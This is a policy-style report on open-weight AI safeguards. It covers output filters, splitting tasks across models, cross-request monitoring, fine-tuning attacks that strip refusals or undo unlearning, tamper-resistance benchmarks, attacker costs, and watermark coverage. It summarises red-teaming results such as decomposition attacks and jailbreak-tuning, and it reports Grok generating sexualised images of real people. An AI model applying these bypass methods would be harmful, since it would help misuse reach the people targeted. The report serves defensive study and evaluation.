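With open weights, every operator chooses whether to use an output filter. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter in 2022, but its makers obscured how it worked and documented it poorly. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. They found that it was meant to catch sexual images but did not check for violence or gore, and that disturbing images got past it easily.

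Stable Diffusion's filter was a separate piece of code that checked the finished image. Anyone who ran the model on their own computer could delete the filter without understanding it, and the generator would work just as well. Keeping the filter's details secret therefore mostly hurt operators who wanted to use it, because they couldn't easily tell what it missed or improve it. Rando and colleagues recommend that developers publish and document such measures fully.

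Some developers now release filters as standalone models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which are classifiers that anyone can download and run alongside any generator. A small company building an app on an open model can use one instead of developing its own, and can train it further on the kinds of abuse it sees. Cost is also becoming a weaker excuse for leaving filters out. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier of 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. Someone still has to train a probe for each model.

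These tools help only if the operator is willing to use them. In the running example, the person at home has no reason to install a filter against their own requests. Their copy of the model still has its refusal training, which a later section discusses. The third-party website may use a filter, a weaker one or none, and the user usually can't tell which.

A filter's accuracy doesn't measure the safety of a pipeline that leaves the filter out. Suppose people make 1,000 harmful requests, of which 600 go to filtered services and 400 to unfiltered ones that answer everything. If the filters catch 99%, 6 requests succeed at the filtered services and 406 succeed in total. Improving the filters to 99.9% reduces the total to about 401. The real total would be higher, because some people blocked by a filtered service will try an unfiltered one.

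### Splitting a task between two models

A person can split a task between a strong, guarded model and a weaker, unguarded one, using the first for the parts that look harmless and the second for the rest. In the running example, the hosted app might help with the style of a local newspaper and explain how a city awards its building contracts. The app's filters may have nothing to block in those answers, even if they work perfectly. An open model at home could then add the accusation and make the photograph.

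In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps an attacker to split a harmful question into harmless-looking parts. A small open model splits the question, sends the parts to a guarded model and works out a final answer from the replies. To test this, they needed questions that guarded models refuse and weak models can't answer, but the questions in most existing safety tests meet neither condition. They had a strong model rewrite questions from an older test to be harder and more harmful, then filtered 4,800 candidates down to 50 multiple-choice questions in biology, plus some in cybersecurity.

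The table shows how often the attacker got the right answer to a biology question. The middle column gives the most successful of four jailbreaks for each model.

| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Task split between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

Splitting the task into harmless-looking parts gave the largest advantage against GPT-5, which refused almost every direct question and resisted jailbreaks best. It still answered 48% of the parts. Splitting also beat the best jailbreak against o3, but the best jailbreak did slightly better against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

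The rise from 1% to 51% somewhat overstates the help, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Guessing on questions with four options would score about 25%, and the small model alone did little better. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from laboratory work. But the extra right answers seemed to come from the guarded model's knowledge, because splitting up questions doesn't help by itself. When Brown and colleagues used questions that the strong model would answer directly, splitting them up made the results worse.

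This method matters most when the open model can't do the whole task alone. As open models improve, fewer tasks will need a guarded model's help, and writing a short fake news story probably doesn't need it now.

### Judging requests together

A filter that checks one request at a time is unlikely to catch a harmful task that has been divided well into separate requests. Brown and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.71 at recognising jailbreak prompts and 0.60 at recognising the parts of a divided task. After training on examples of these attacks, it reached 0.89 and 0.76. They also cite people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. Those people asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as many honest applicants do.

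Stateful monitoring judges a user's requests together. Brown and colleagues simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests. For each user, the monitor selected up to 30 of the most suspicious requests, and a language model read them together to decide whether to flag the account. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With Llama Guard, a smaller, specially trained model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Judging requests together therefore helps most when the judge is good at recognizing how they relate. False alarms rose sharply when only a small share of a user's requests were harmful. The method also assumes that the provider can link all of a person's requests, which is difficult if the person uses several accounts.

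Monitoring of this kind requires the operator to keep records. Anthropic began storing all traffic for 30 days with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company can't detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts if it deletes each conversation immediately. Banks and other regulated businesses objected to the storage, so Anthropic built a version in which the records stay in the customer's own cloud account. This version entered public beta on November 23, 2026, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. Software looks for patterns across requests, and the customer's security team reads the flagged conversations and reports back. This should work well against stolen passwords or a rogue employee, but it depends more on trust if the customer itself is misusing the model.

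Monitoring can also use the main model itself. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude write a short safety assessment of each conversation after it responds. With Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, more expensive classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out anything that both missed. Zhang, Xia and colleagues do report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't.

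A 1% false-positive rate would be too high for blocking. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations contain 100 harmful ones. The method would flag about 78 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. The assessments mark conversations for investigation but don't block anything, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. Each includes a priority score so reviewers can start with the most serious cases.

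A provider can connect only the requests it receives, however good its monitoring is. If the person in the running example asks one company about building contracts and another about newspaper style, then writes the accusation at home, each company's records contain a few ordinary questions.

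## Can safeguards inside the weights survive modification?

An operator who runs an open model without filters or account monitoring still gets whatever safeguards the developer trained into the weights. In the running example, the unmodified model may therefore refuse when the person using it at home asks for a story about a bribe that never happened. That person could reword the request, as they could with a hosted service, but they could also change the weights or download a copy that somebody else has changed.

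How hard it is to defeat a safeguard by modifying the weights depends on which method the developer used. Refusal training suppresses a behaviour but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. A developer can also filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material.

### Suppressing, removing and never teaching

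A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, from trillions of tokens of text. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. It changes when the model uses its knowledge but need not erase any of it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compares the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Someone who wants to undo the refusals only has to alter the wrapper, because the developer's pre-training has already supplied the knowledge.

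OpenAI tested whether the refusals in its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b survive further training (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The released version scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the refusals away and trained the model further in biology and web browsing, it beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The extra training explains part of the gain, but removing the refusals alone brought the refusal rate close to zero while the model kept its general ability.

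Circuit breaking, an unlearning method, trains a finished model on two kinds of text. On dangerous subjects, it pushes the model's internal activity away from its original pattern to scramble the information. On ordinary subjects, it keeps the activity as it was. The model then does badly in an exam on the dangerous subject, as if it had forgotten the material. But according to Casper and colleagues, hostile fine-tuning has consistently undone the leading safety fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of steps, where each step is one update of the weights after a batch of examples. A model that relearns a subject that quickly probably still had the knowledge after unlearning.

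If data filtering kept the model from learning a subject, the attacker has to find the right texts and train the model on them. Filtering is the hardest of these safeguards to add late, because the developer has to do it before pre-training. A developer who discovers after training that the filter missed too much may have to retrain the model from scratch.

### What an attacker can spend

Every safeguard in the weights fails if the attacker trains the model long enough on enough of the right data. A claim of tamper resistance must therefore state the attacker's budget, which has four parts.

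1. Data is the material the attacker trains on. A few examples of a model complying with harmful requests can be enough to suppress refusals, but teaching a missing science takes a large collection of specialist documents.
2. Training steps are the number of times the attacker updates the weights. A step may involve 8 short examples or 800 long ones.
3. Compute is the processor time for all of those steps, including the attempts that fail.
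4. Skill covers choosing the settings, noticing when the training has damaged the model, and recognising whether its answers are correct.

Ready-made software can replace much of the skill needed to remove safeguards. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that the Financial Times removed the refusals from a Meta model in under ten minutes without specialist hardware.

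Only one person needs the budget to remove a safeguard, as with a watermark in the weights, because that person can publish the modified copy. A safeguard therefore has to withstand the best-equipped person who is willing to share the result. The website in the fourth setup of the running example could run such a copy, and its visitors would need no skill.

### Training against simulated tampering

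Some developers try to make models harder to tamper with by training them against simulated attacks. The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, and then repeats four steps.

1. A simulated attacker takes the current model and fine-tunes it, for example for 64 steps on text about the dangerous subject. This is the inner loop.
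2. The software measures how much of the dangerous ability the attacker has recovered.
3. It works out how to adjust the model from before the attack so that the same attack would recover less.
4. It makes a small adjustment in that direction, while also penalising any loss of ordinary ability. This completes one round of the outer loop.

The training for the weapons-related subjects used 750 rounds with a variety of simulated attackers. In simplified form, it minimises

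λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after the simulated tampering. L_TR is high if the attacked model has regained the dangerous ability, and E averages over the attackers. L_retain is high if the model has become worse at ordinary text. The two λ constants set how much each goal counts. For biology, resisting the attack counted four times as much as keeping ordinary ability.

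An exact version of the third step would trace how each original weight affects the outcome of the whole attack, which may not be feasible for a large model. TAR approximates this by calculating which change would improve the attacked model and applying that change to the original.

The safeguard's resistance depended heavily on how L_TR measured the attacker's failure. When L_TR rewarded the model for predicting dangerous text badly after an attack, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attacker's training, and the attacker quickly recovered. The final version for dangerous knowledge rewards the model for being uncertain, with its probability spread over many possible next tokens. This eventually hindered the simulated attacker throughout its training.

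To test the result, the researchers attacked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. They then gave it multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of weapons-related specialist knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself. The table shows the percentage of biology questions answered correctly. RMU and LLMU are two earlier unlearning methods.

| Safeguard | General knowledge | Biology before attacks | Biology after attacks (average) |
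|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Before the attacks, the three safeguards looked about equally good. Afterward, the two unlearned models had regained most of their lost knowledge, while TAR's average score was still fairly close to chance. Its scores for chemistry and cybersecurity were even closer, at 27% and 29%. But the TAR models lost an average of 10.6 percentage points of general knowledge, which few developers would accept in a product.

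TAR was much less successful at protecting refusals. After tampering, jailbreak prompts worked 64% of the time on the TAR model and 73% of the time on a model with ordinary refusal training. In the biology tests, some attacks also did much better than the average. TAR resisted less reliably when the attacker trained only a small add-on to the model or used an update size that the simulated attackers hadn't tried. A real attacker can try several settings and keep whichever works.

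### Later tests of tamper resistance

Developers of defences have usually chosen their own attacks, data and measures, so their results are hard to compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test for safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, and applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Six are fine-tuning with harmful intent, two are fine-tuning on harmless data, and one disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs.

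Software tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, for a total of about 7,560 attempts. A separate grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each combination, Hossain and colleagues reported the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Without this cap, the search for harmful results could greatly reduce a model's accuracy, which fell from 59% to 18% for Qwen3-8B.

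All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt, was the most effective attack on 14 of the models and averaged 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it trained only an add-on, so an attacker wouldn't lose much by using either method instead.

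The ranking of the models offers developers little guidance on how to make a model resist tampering. In the Qwen3 family, the versions with additional training after pre-training were somewhat less harmful after tampering than the base versions. In the Llama 3 family, the versions with additional training were more harmful. They refused about as often as the base versions, so the difference apparently came from their better-written answers. Larger models did no better. In a smaller trial, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning on just 64 examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version.

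Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, though much less. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, scores averaged 0.35 across the two kinds of harmless fine-tuning. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore weaken the model's refusals unintentionally, much as ordinary fine-tuning can erase a watermark.

Five of the 21 models came with published defences, including TAR. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, more than any of the others. But before any attack, the model with TAR scored about 0.18 on the general knowledge test, compared with 0.45 without it. Some of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

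Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. With four of them, average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the three models. Two others ruined the Llama models' general knowledge, and the attacks still reached a harmfulness score of at least 0.70. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

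The defences did better against a much weaker attacker, who had at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. With settings tuned for this attacker, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, the same kind of tuning left every harmfulness score at 0.82 or higher. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers might be able to enforce these limits by capping the steps and screening the data, but nobody can enforce them on a person who has the weights.

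A threat model can also omit a whole class of attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that defences designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning also fail against methods that involve no fine-tuning.

### Leaving the knowledge out

*TamperBench* covers only safeguards that make a model refuse. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model withstands modification better if it never learned biology that could be relevant to weapons.

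A language model first drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, and simple software searched the training data for them. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then identify which of the rest to remove. The search and the classifier together used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the final model.

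O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the term search flagged, which was 8.4% of the pre-training documents. A milder filter used the classifier in the last stage of training, where it removed about 5% of the documents instead of 9.4%. Both filters erred towards removing too much, including a good deal of harmless biology.

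The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense. Measuring the gaps in their knowledge was harder. On the original four-option WMDP biology questions, always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the options are never presented side by side, on which the filtered models did no better than chance.

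The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. These models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

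The filtered models could still use the information if it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but only while the weights were unmodified. No model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

It's unclear how much this weakness matters in practice. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it without the model. But Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, and the same may be true of models. If so, a model that doesn't know the subject would also be a worse research assistant, though they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

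O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the subject to the training data, hoping to make the filtered models even harder to retrain. This brought no convincing benefit and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. They speculate that even false biology taught the models enough about the style of the subject to guess better.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered out some hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general ability whose training data hadn't been reduced this way, but the two did about equally well. Halving a dataset leaves the model plenty to learn from, so this is a much weaker test than removing nearly everything. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, though,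 were small and not competitive with others of their size. Nobody knows whether a much more capable model could work out the missing parts from the science that remains.

Data filtering also seems to work much better against some dangers than others. When other researchers removed toxic text from the training data, the models sometimes became easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or obedience to harmful requests. The fake story in the running example belongs with the general tendencies, because writing a plausible article about a bribe takes no rare knowledge and the person would put the candidate's name and the accusation in the prompt.

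### From training steps to cost

Researchers usually report tamper resistance in training steps, which makes the results look more reassuring than they are. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps, a record for this kind of research, but those steps used only 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the number used in the model's original training.

The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. If each attack took that long, it used 34 processor-hours, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, or about one cent per step. At that rate, breaking a safeguard that lasts 500 steps would cost the attacker about $5 in computing, and breaking one that lasts 10,000 steps would cost about $100.

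Casper and colleagues' survey similarly estimates that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finishing in minutes would require faster processors, more of them, or smaller batches than O'Brien and colleagues used, but the cost is in the same range. Each step also costs more on a larger model. A model ten times as large needs roughly ten times as much computing per step, so resistance to 10,000 steps protects a large model better than a small one.

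A fuller estimate of the attacker's cost would be

cost ≈ data + (attempts × steps × cost per step) + skilled work

With 40 attempts per attack, as in *TamperBench*, the 10,000-step attack costs about $4,000 in computing. Data could cost much more. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data for a real attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts' time. They add that how the quality of such data affects the result is not well understood.

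If this is right, data filtering protects a model mainly by making the attacker find and prepare the missing texts. The number of training steps matters less, because extra steps take little compute. Refusal training doesn't give comparable protection, because an attacker can undo it with a few examples that are easy to write.

Developers also have to compare the attacker's cost with the alternatives. If it would cost $50,000 to turn a new model into a useful assistant for some crime, nobody would pay that when an older model without safeguards is free to download and does the job just as well. Before releasing a model, a developer therefore needs to know how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make it and how much that would add to what attackers already have.

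### Attacking a model before its release

Wallace and colleagues tried to answer both questions for gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, which is too little to train a comparable model from scratch. This threat model is far more demanding than one that limits the attacker to 500 steps.

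Researchers attacked the model with the reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They first trained it to stop refusing requests, then made one version as good as possible at biology and another as good as possible at breaking into computer systems.

The biology version improved substantially, but it beat o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on only one of OpenAI's internal tests, and by a single point. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On four tests from SecureBio, an outside organisation, the attacked model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model, with web browsing.

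The cybersecurity version hardly improved on the original model. The original had never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools. In simulated company networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models, but wouldn't advance them much. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. Wallace and colleagues could not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so those models' worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores, which would make the added risk from gpt-oss smaller. But the attack on gpt-oss may have been too weak. Its training data was fairly limited and its tools were simple, so a determined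 attacker might get more out of the model.

At least one developer, Thinking Machines, has done something similar. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the company's tests of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, including a fine-tuning study to bring out their worst-case abilities. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release, and one of them tested the model's help with weapons and cyberattacks. The company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

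Such tests are still unusual. Casper and colleagues looked at the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language model families from January to October 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, one, for gpt-oss, described attacking the model by fine-tuning, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Developers may have done more than they reported. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to open weights. Of the 37 model families it reviewed, released between 2025 and April 2026, one met all four criteria and most met none.

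If developers compare a new model only with existing open models, each release can be slightly more dangerous than the last, and every developer can truthfully report a small added risk while the total risk keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk too. Thinking Machines also asked whether Inkling would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, for instance because it is easy to customise and can work with images and sound.

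## How much content and misuse falls outside these measures?

A watermark that survives 90% of the time helps only with images that an operator marked in the first place. The coverage of a mark is the share of AI-made content that people can recognise by it, and it is the product of two numbers:

coverage = s × r

Here s is the share of content from operators who mark their output, and r is the chance that the mark survives until somebody checks.

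### What can a fact-checker conclude from a missing mark?

Suppose a fact-checker receives 1,000 images, of which 400 are AI-made and 600 are ordinary photographs. If 70% of the AI images come from marking operators and 90% of the marks survive, coverage is 63%, and the detector finds a mark on 252 images. The detector cannot distinguish the other 148 AI images from the 600 photographs. An image without a detectable mark therefore has about a 20% chance (148/748) of being AI-made, down from 40% before the check, so the missing mark is useful evidence.

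Now suppose that the people who made the 400 AI images wanted to deceive, and chose their tools so that only 10% of the images came from operators that mark their output. Coverage falls to 9%, because the detector finds only 36 marks. The other 364 AI images are among the 964 images without a detected mark. The probability that one of these 964 is AI-made is about 38%, compared with 40% before the check, so the fact-checker learns almost nothing from not finding a mark.

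In general, a missing mark multiplies the odds that an image is AI-made by 1 − s × r. The table gives the results for other values, again starting from 40%.

| Share from marking operators (s) | Marks that survive (r) | Coverage | Chance that an image without a mark is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 9% |
| 70% | 100% | 70% | 17% |
| 70% | 90% | 63% | 20% |
| 70% | 30% | 21% | 34% |
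| 10% | 100% | 10% | 38% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 38% |

Making watermarks impossible to remove barely helps if only 10% of images were watermarked in the first place. Most watermarking research tries to increase the share of watermarks that survive removal attempts, but among people who choose their tools carefully, the share of images that are watermarked at all is usually lower.

Finding a mark is much better evidence of an image's origin than not finding one. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of photographs, it flags 6 of the 600. In the first case, 252 of the 258 flagged images are AI-made (98%), and in the second, 36 of 42 (86%).

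### How many services mark their images

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 image services, and their results give a rough idea of how common marking was in 2025. Nineteen of the services (38%) used some kind of machine-readable mark. The researchers made at least two images with each service, searched them for watermarks and metadata, including C2PA records, and read the services' documentation and any public code.

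| Kind of service | Tested | Any machine-readable mark | Watermark in the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that run their own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Apps and sites that use a model through an API | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Apps and sites that offer others' models under their own name | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 19 | 8 |

The 38% figure overstates how many services mark their images reliably. Eight services put a watermark in the pixels, but five of them did so in only some of their images. Only Google's Gemini, Stability AI's DreamStudio and an app called ChatBox did so consistently. The other 11 marking services relied on metadata, which is easily lost. Both s and r were therefore low for much of this market.

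However, 38% is the share of services that mark their images, while s in the formula is the share of images that are marked. Suppose one service makes 910 of every 1,000 images and marks them all, while nine small ones make 10 each and mark none. Only 10% of the services mark their images, but s is 91%. Large companies were the most likely to mark images, so s for all AI images was probably well above 38%. For people who want unmarked images, s could be close to zero, because they could use any of the 31 services, out of 50, that didn't mark them.

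The test may also have underestimated or overestimated the use of watermarks. It could have missed secret watermarks, since some companies don't share their detectors, and it left out everything people generate on their own computers. It also predates the European Union's marking rules, which began to apply in August 2026, so repeating it today could give quite different results.

### Why an operator might not mark

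A provider that watermarks its text can lose customers, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider this mismatch the most fundamental barrier to watermarking text. Users who don't want an AI label on their writing can switch to a provider that doesn't add one or run an open model at home, so the first company to watermark risks losing business. The public may not gain much, because the users who leave probably include many of those the watermark was meant to catch.

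The risk would be smaller if every hosted service marked its text, because people could no longer avoid the mark by switching between them. Regulation can push companies to do this. OpenAI, for example, began introducing its text watermark only when European law required marking. But Liu and colleagues point out that rules apply only within a jurisdiction and don't reach open models that people run locally. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 3 of the 40 services they tested outside Hugging Face had a provider listed in an EU country.

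Liu and colleagues also mention that the mark is easy to remove, that a public detector carries risks, and that the mark does not distinguish a model's own writing from its corrections to someone else's. Restricting access to the detector costs money and raises questions of fairness and competition law. Marking corrected text is unfair to people who use a model for help with a second language, and it gives honest customers, too, a reason to prefer an unmarked service.

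A provider benefits from a watermark that keeps its own model's output out of its future training data. It can keep the detector to itself, and users needn't notice anything. Removal of the watermark also matters less, because text that people have edited heavily may be better training material anyway. This may partly explain why some large companies mark their output. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that many of these companies also run a social network, a search engine or a media platform, and suggest that they want to keep those services and their training data clean. Such a watermark helps a fact-checker only if the company shares the detector.

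Liu and colleagues recommend another approach, in-context watermarking, in which someone other than the operator adds the mark. A teacher hides an instruction in an assignment, for example in white text on a white page, for the model to prefer words beginning with certain letters. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot, the answer contains more of those words than expected by chance, and the teacher can count them much as a detector counts green tokens. The operator only has to provide a model that follows instructions well, which it wants to do anyway.

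This doesn't depend on the operator's incentives, but it covers only text that a model writes from that document. A student who notices the instruction can also delete it. In the running example, nobody gives the person a document that could contain a hidden instruction, so the method wouldn't help with the fake story.

### Which tools do people misuse?

The share of services that mark their output doesn't show how much harm gets past all the measures. Researchers have studied sexual deepfakes and abuse imagery more closely than most other misuse, but they have usually counted either the tools or the images.

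*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share customised image models. Almost all were intended to make realistic pictures of a particular real person. People downloaded the tagged models about 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024, an average of over 400 downloads each.

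About 80% were LoRA add-ons. According to online tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues found, making one takes as few as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. Ordinary people can therefore be targets too, and one of the models depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The person in the running example could make one of the candidate, whose campaign has probably published hundreds of photographs.

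Hawkins and colleagues also examined 15,349 of the more popular models on Civitai and Hugging Face from two open families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They identified 2,083 as deepfake models from their names and descriptions, and 96% of those depicted women. Deepfake models made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion models and 29% of the models from Flux, a newer and better family released in August 2024. By that December, 44% of the Flux LoRAs on Civitai were for deepfakes.

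These figures show a large supply of tools that work without any company's filter, and plenty of demand for them. They don't show how many images people made, since one download may lead to none or to thousands. The number of sexual images is even less certain. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai forbids suggestive images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate images to test the models, for ethical reasons. They also couldn't count models that people share privately.

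The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports 3,440 videos, a rise of 26,362%, which implies that analysts had found only about 13 the year before. A news item from October 5, listed alongside IWF's *3,500 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos discovered last year* (2026), reports that more AI-made abuse images appeared between January and June 2026 than in all of 2025.

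The IWF can count only what people report and its analysts recognise, so the true total must be higher, and some of the increase may come from more reporting. Desmarais (2026) reports that investigators find it increasingly hard to distinguish AI images from real photographs, which makes the count even less reliable.

The totals also don't show which tools were used. An image made at home with an open model can look just like one from a hosted service with poor filters. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) mentions material on AI companion sites and in adverts on mainstream social media, so some of it reached people through commercial services, whether or not those services generated it. Attributing the whole increase to open weights would be a mistake.

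In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot run by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people. Other large hosted services blocked this use. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to a letter reported by NBC News and cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind such images.

xAI hosted Grok, so users didn't need to download or modify anything. It could have applied the same kinds of filter as its competitors, so it was a non-cooperative operator. But in the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, xAI was one of the eight companies that ran their own model and marked its images, in its case with metadata. An operator can therefore count as an adopter of marking while allowing images that other operators would block.

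The Grok case shows that keeping weights private doesn't guarantee that anyone uses the available safeguards. Neither this case nor the figures from Civitai and the IWF can show whether hosted services or open models produce more of these images.

### How far behind are open models?

For tasks that need a very capable model, a hosted service's filters and monitoring cover most misuse until an open model can do the same task. The time open models take to catch up is therefore a rough measure of how long those safeguards can restrict a new ability.

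*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the gap was 177 days.

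The gap grows as time passes between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found that the gap averaged four months from January to May 2026.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four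 months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

These two estimates use different tests and models, so they don't necessarily mean that the gap widened over the summer. It could have widened, because two closed models had made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI warned that its result was not a prediction of whether open models would match them.

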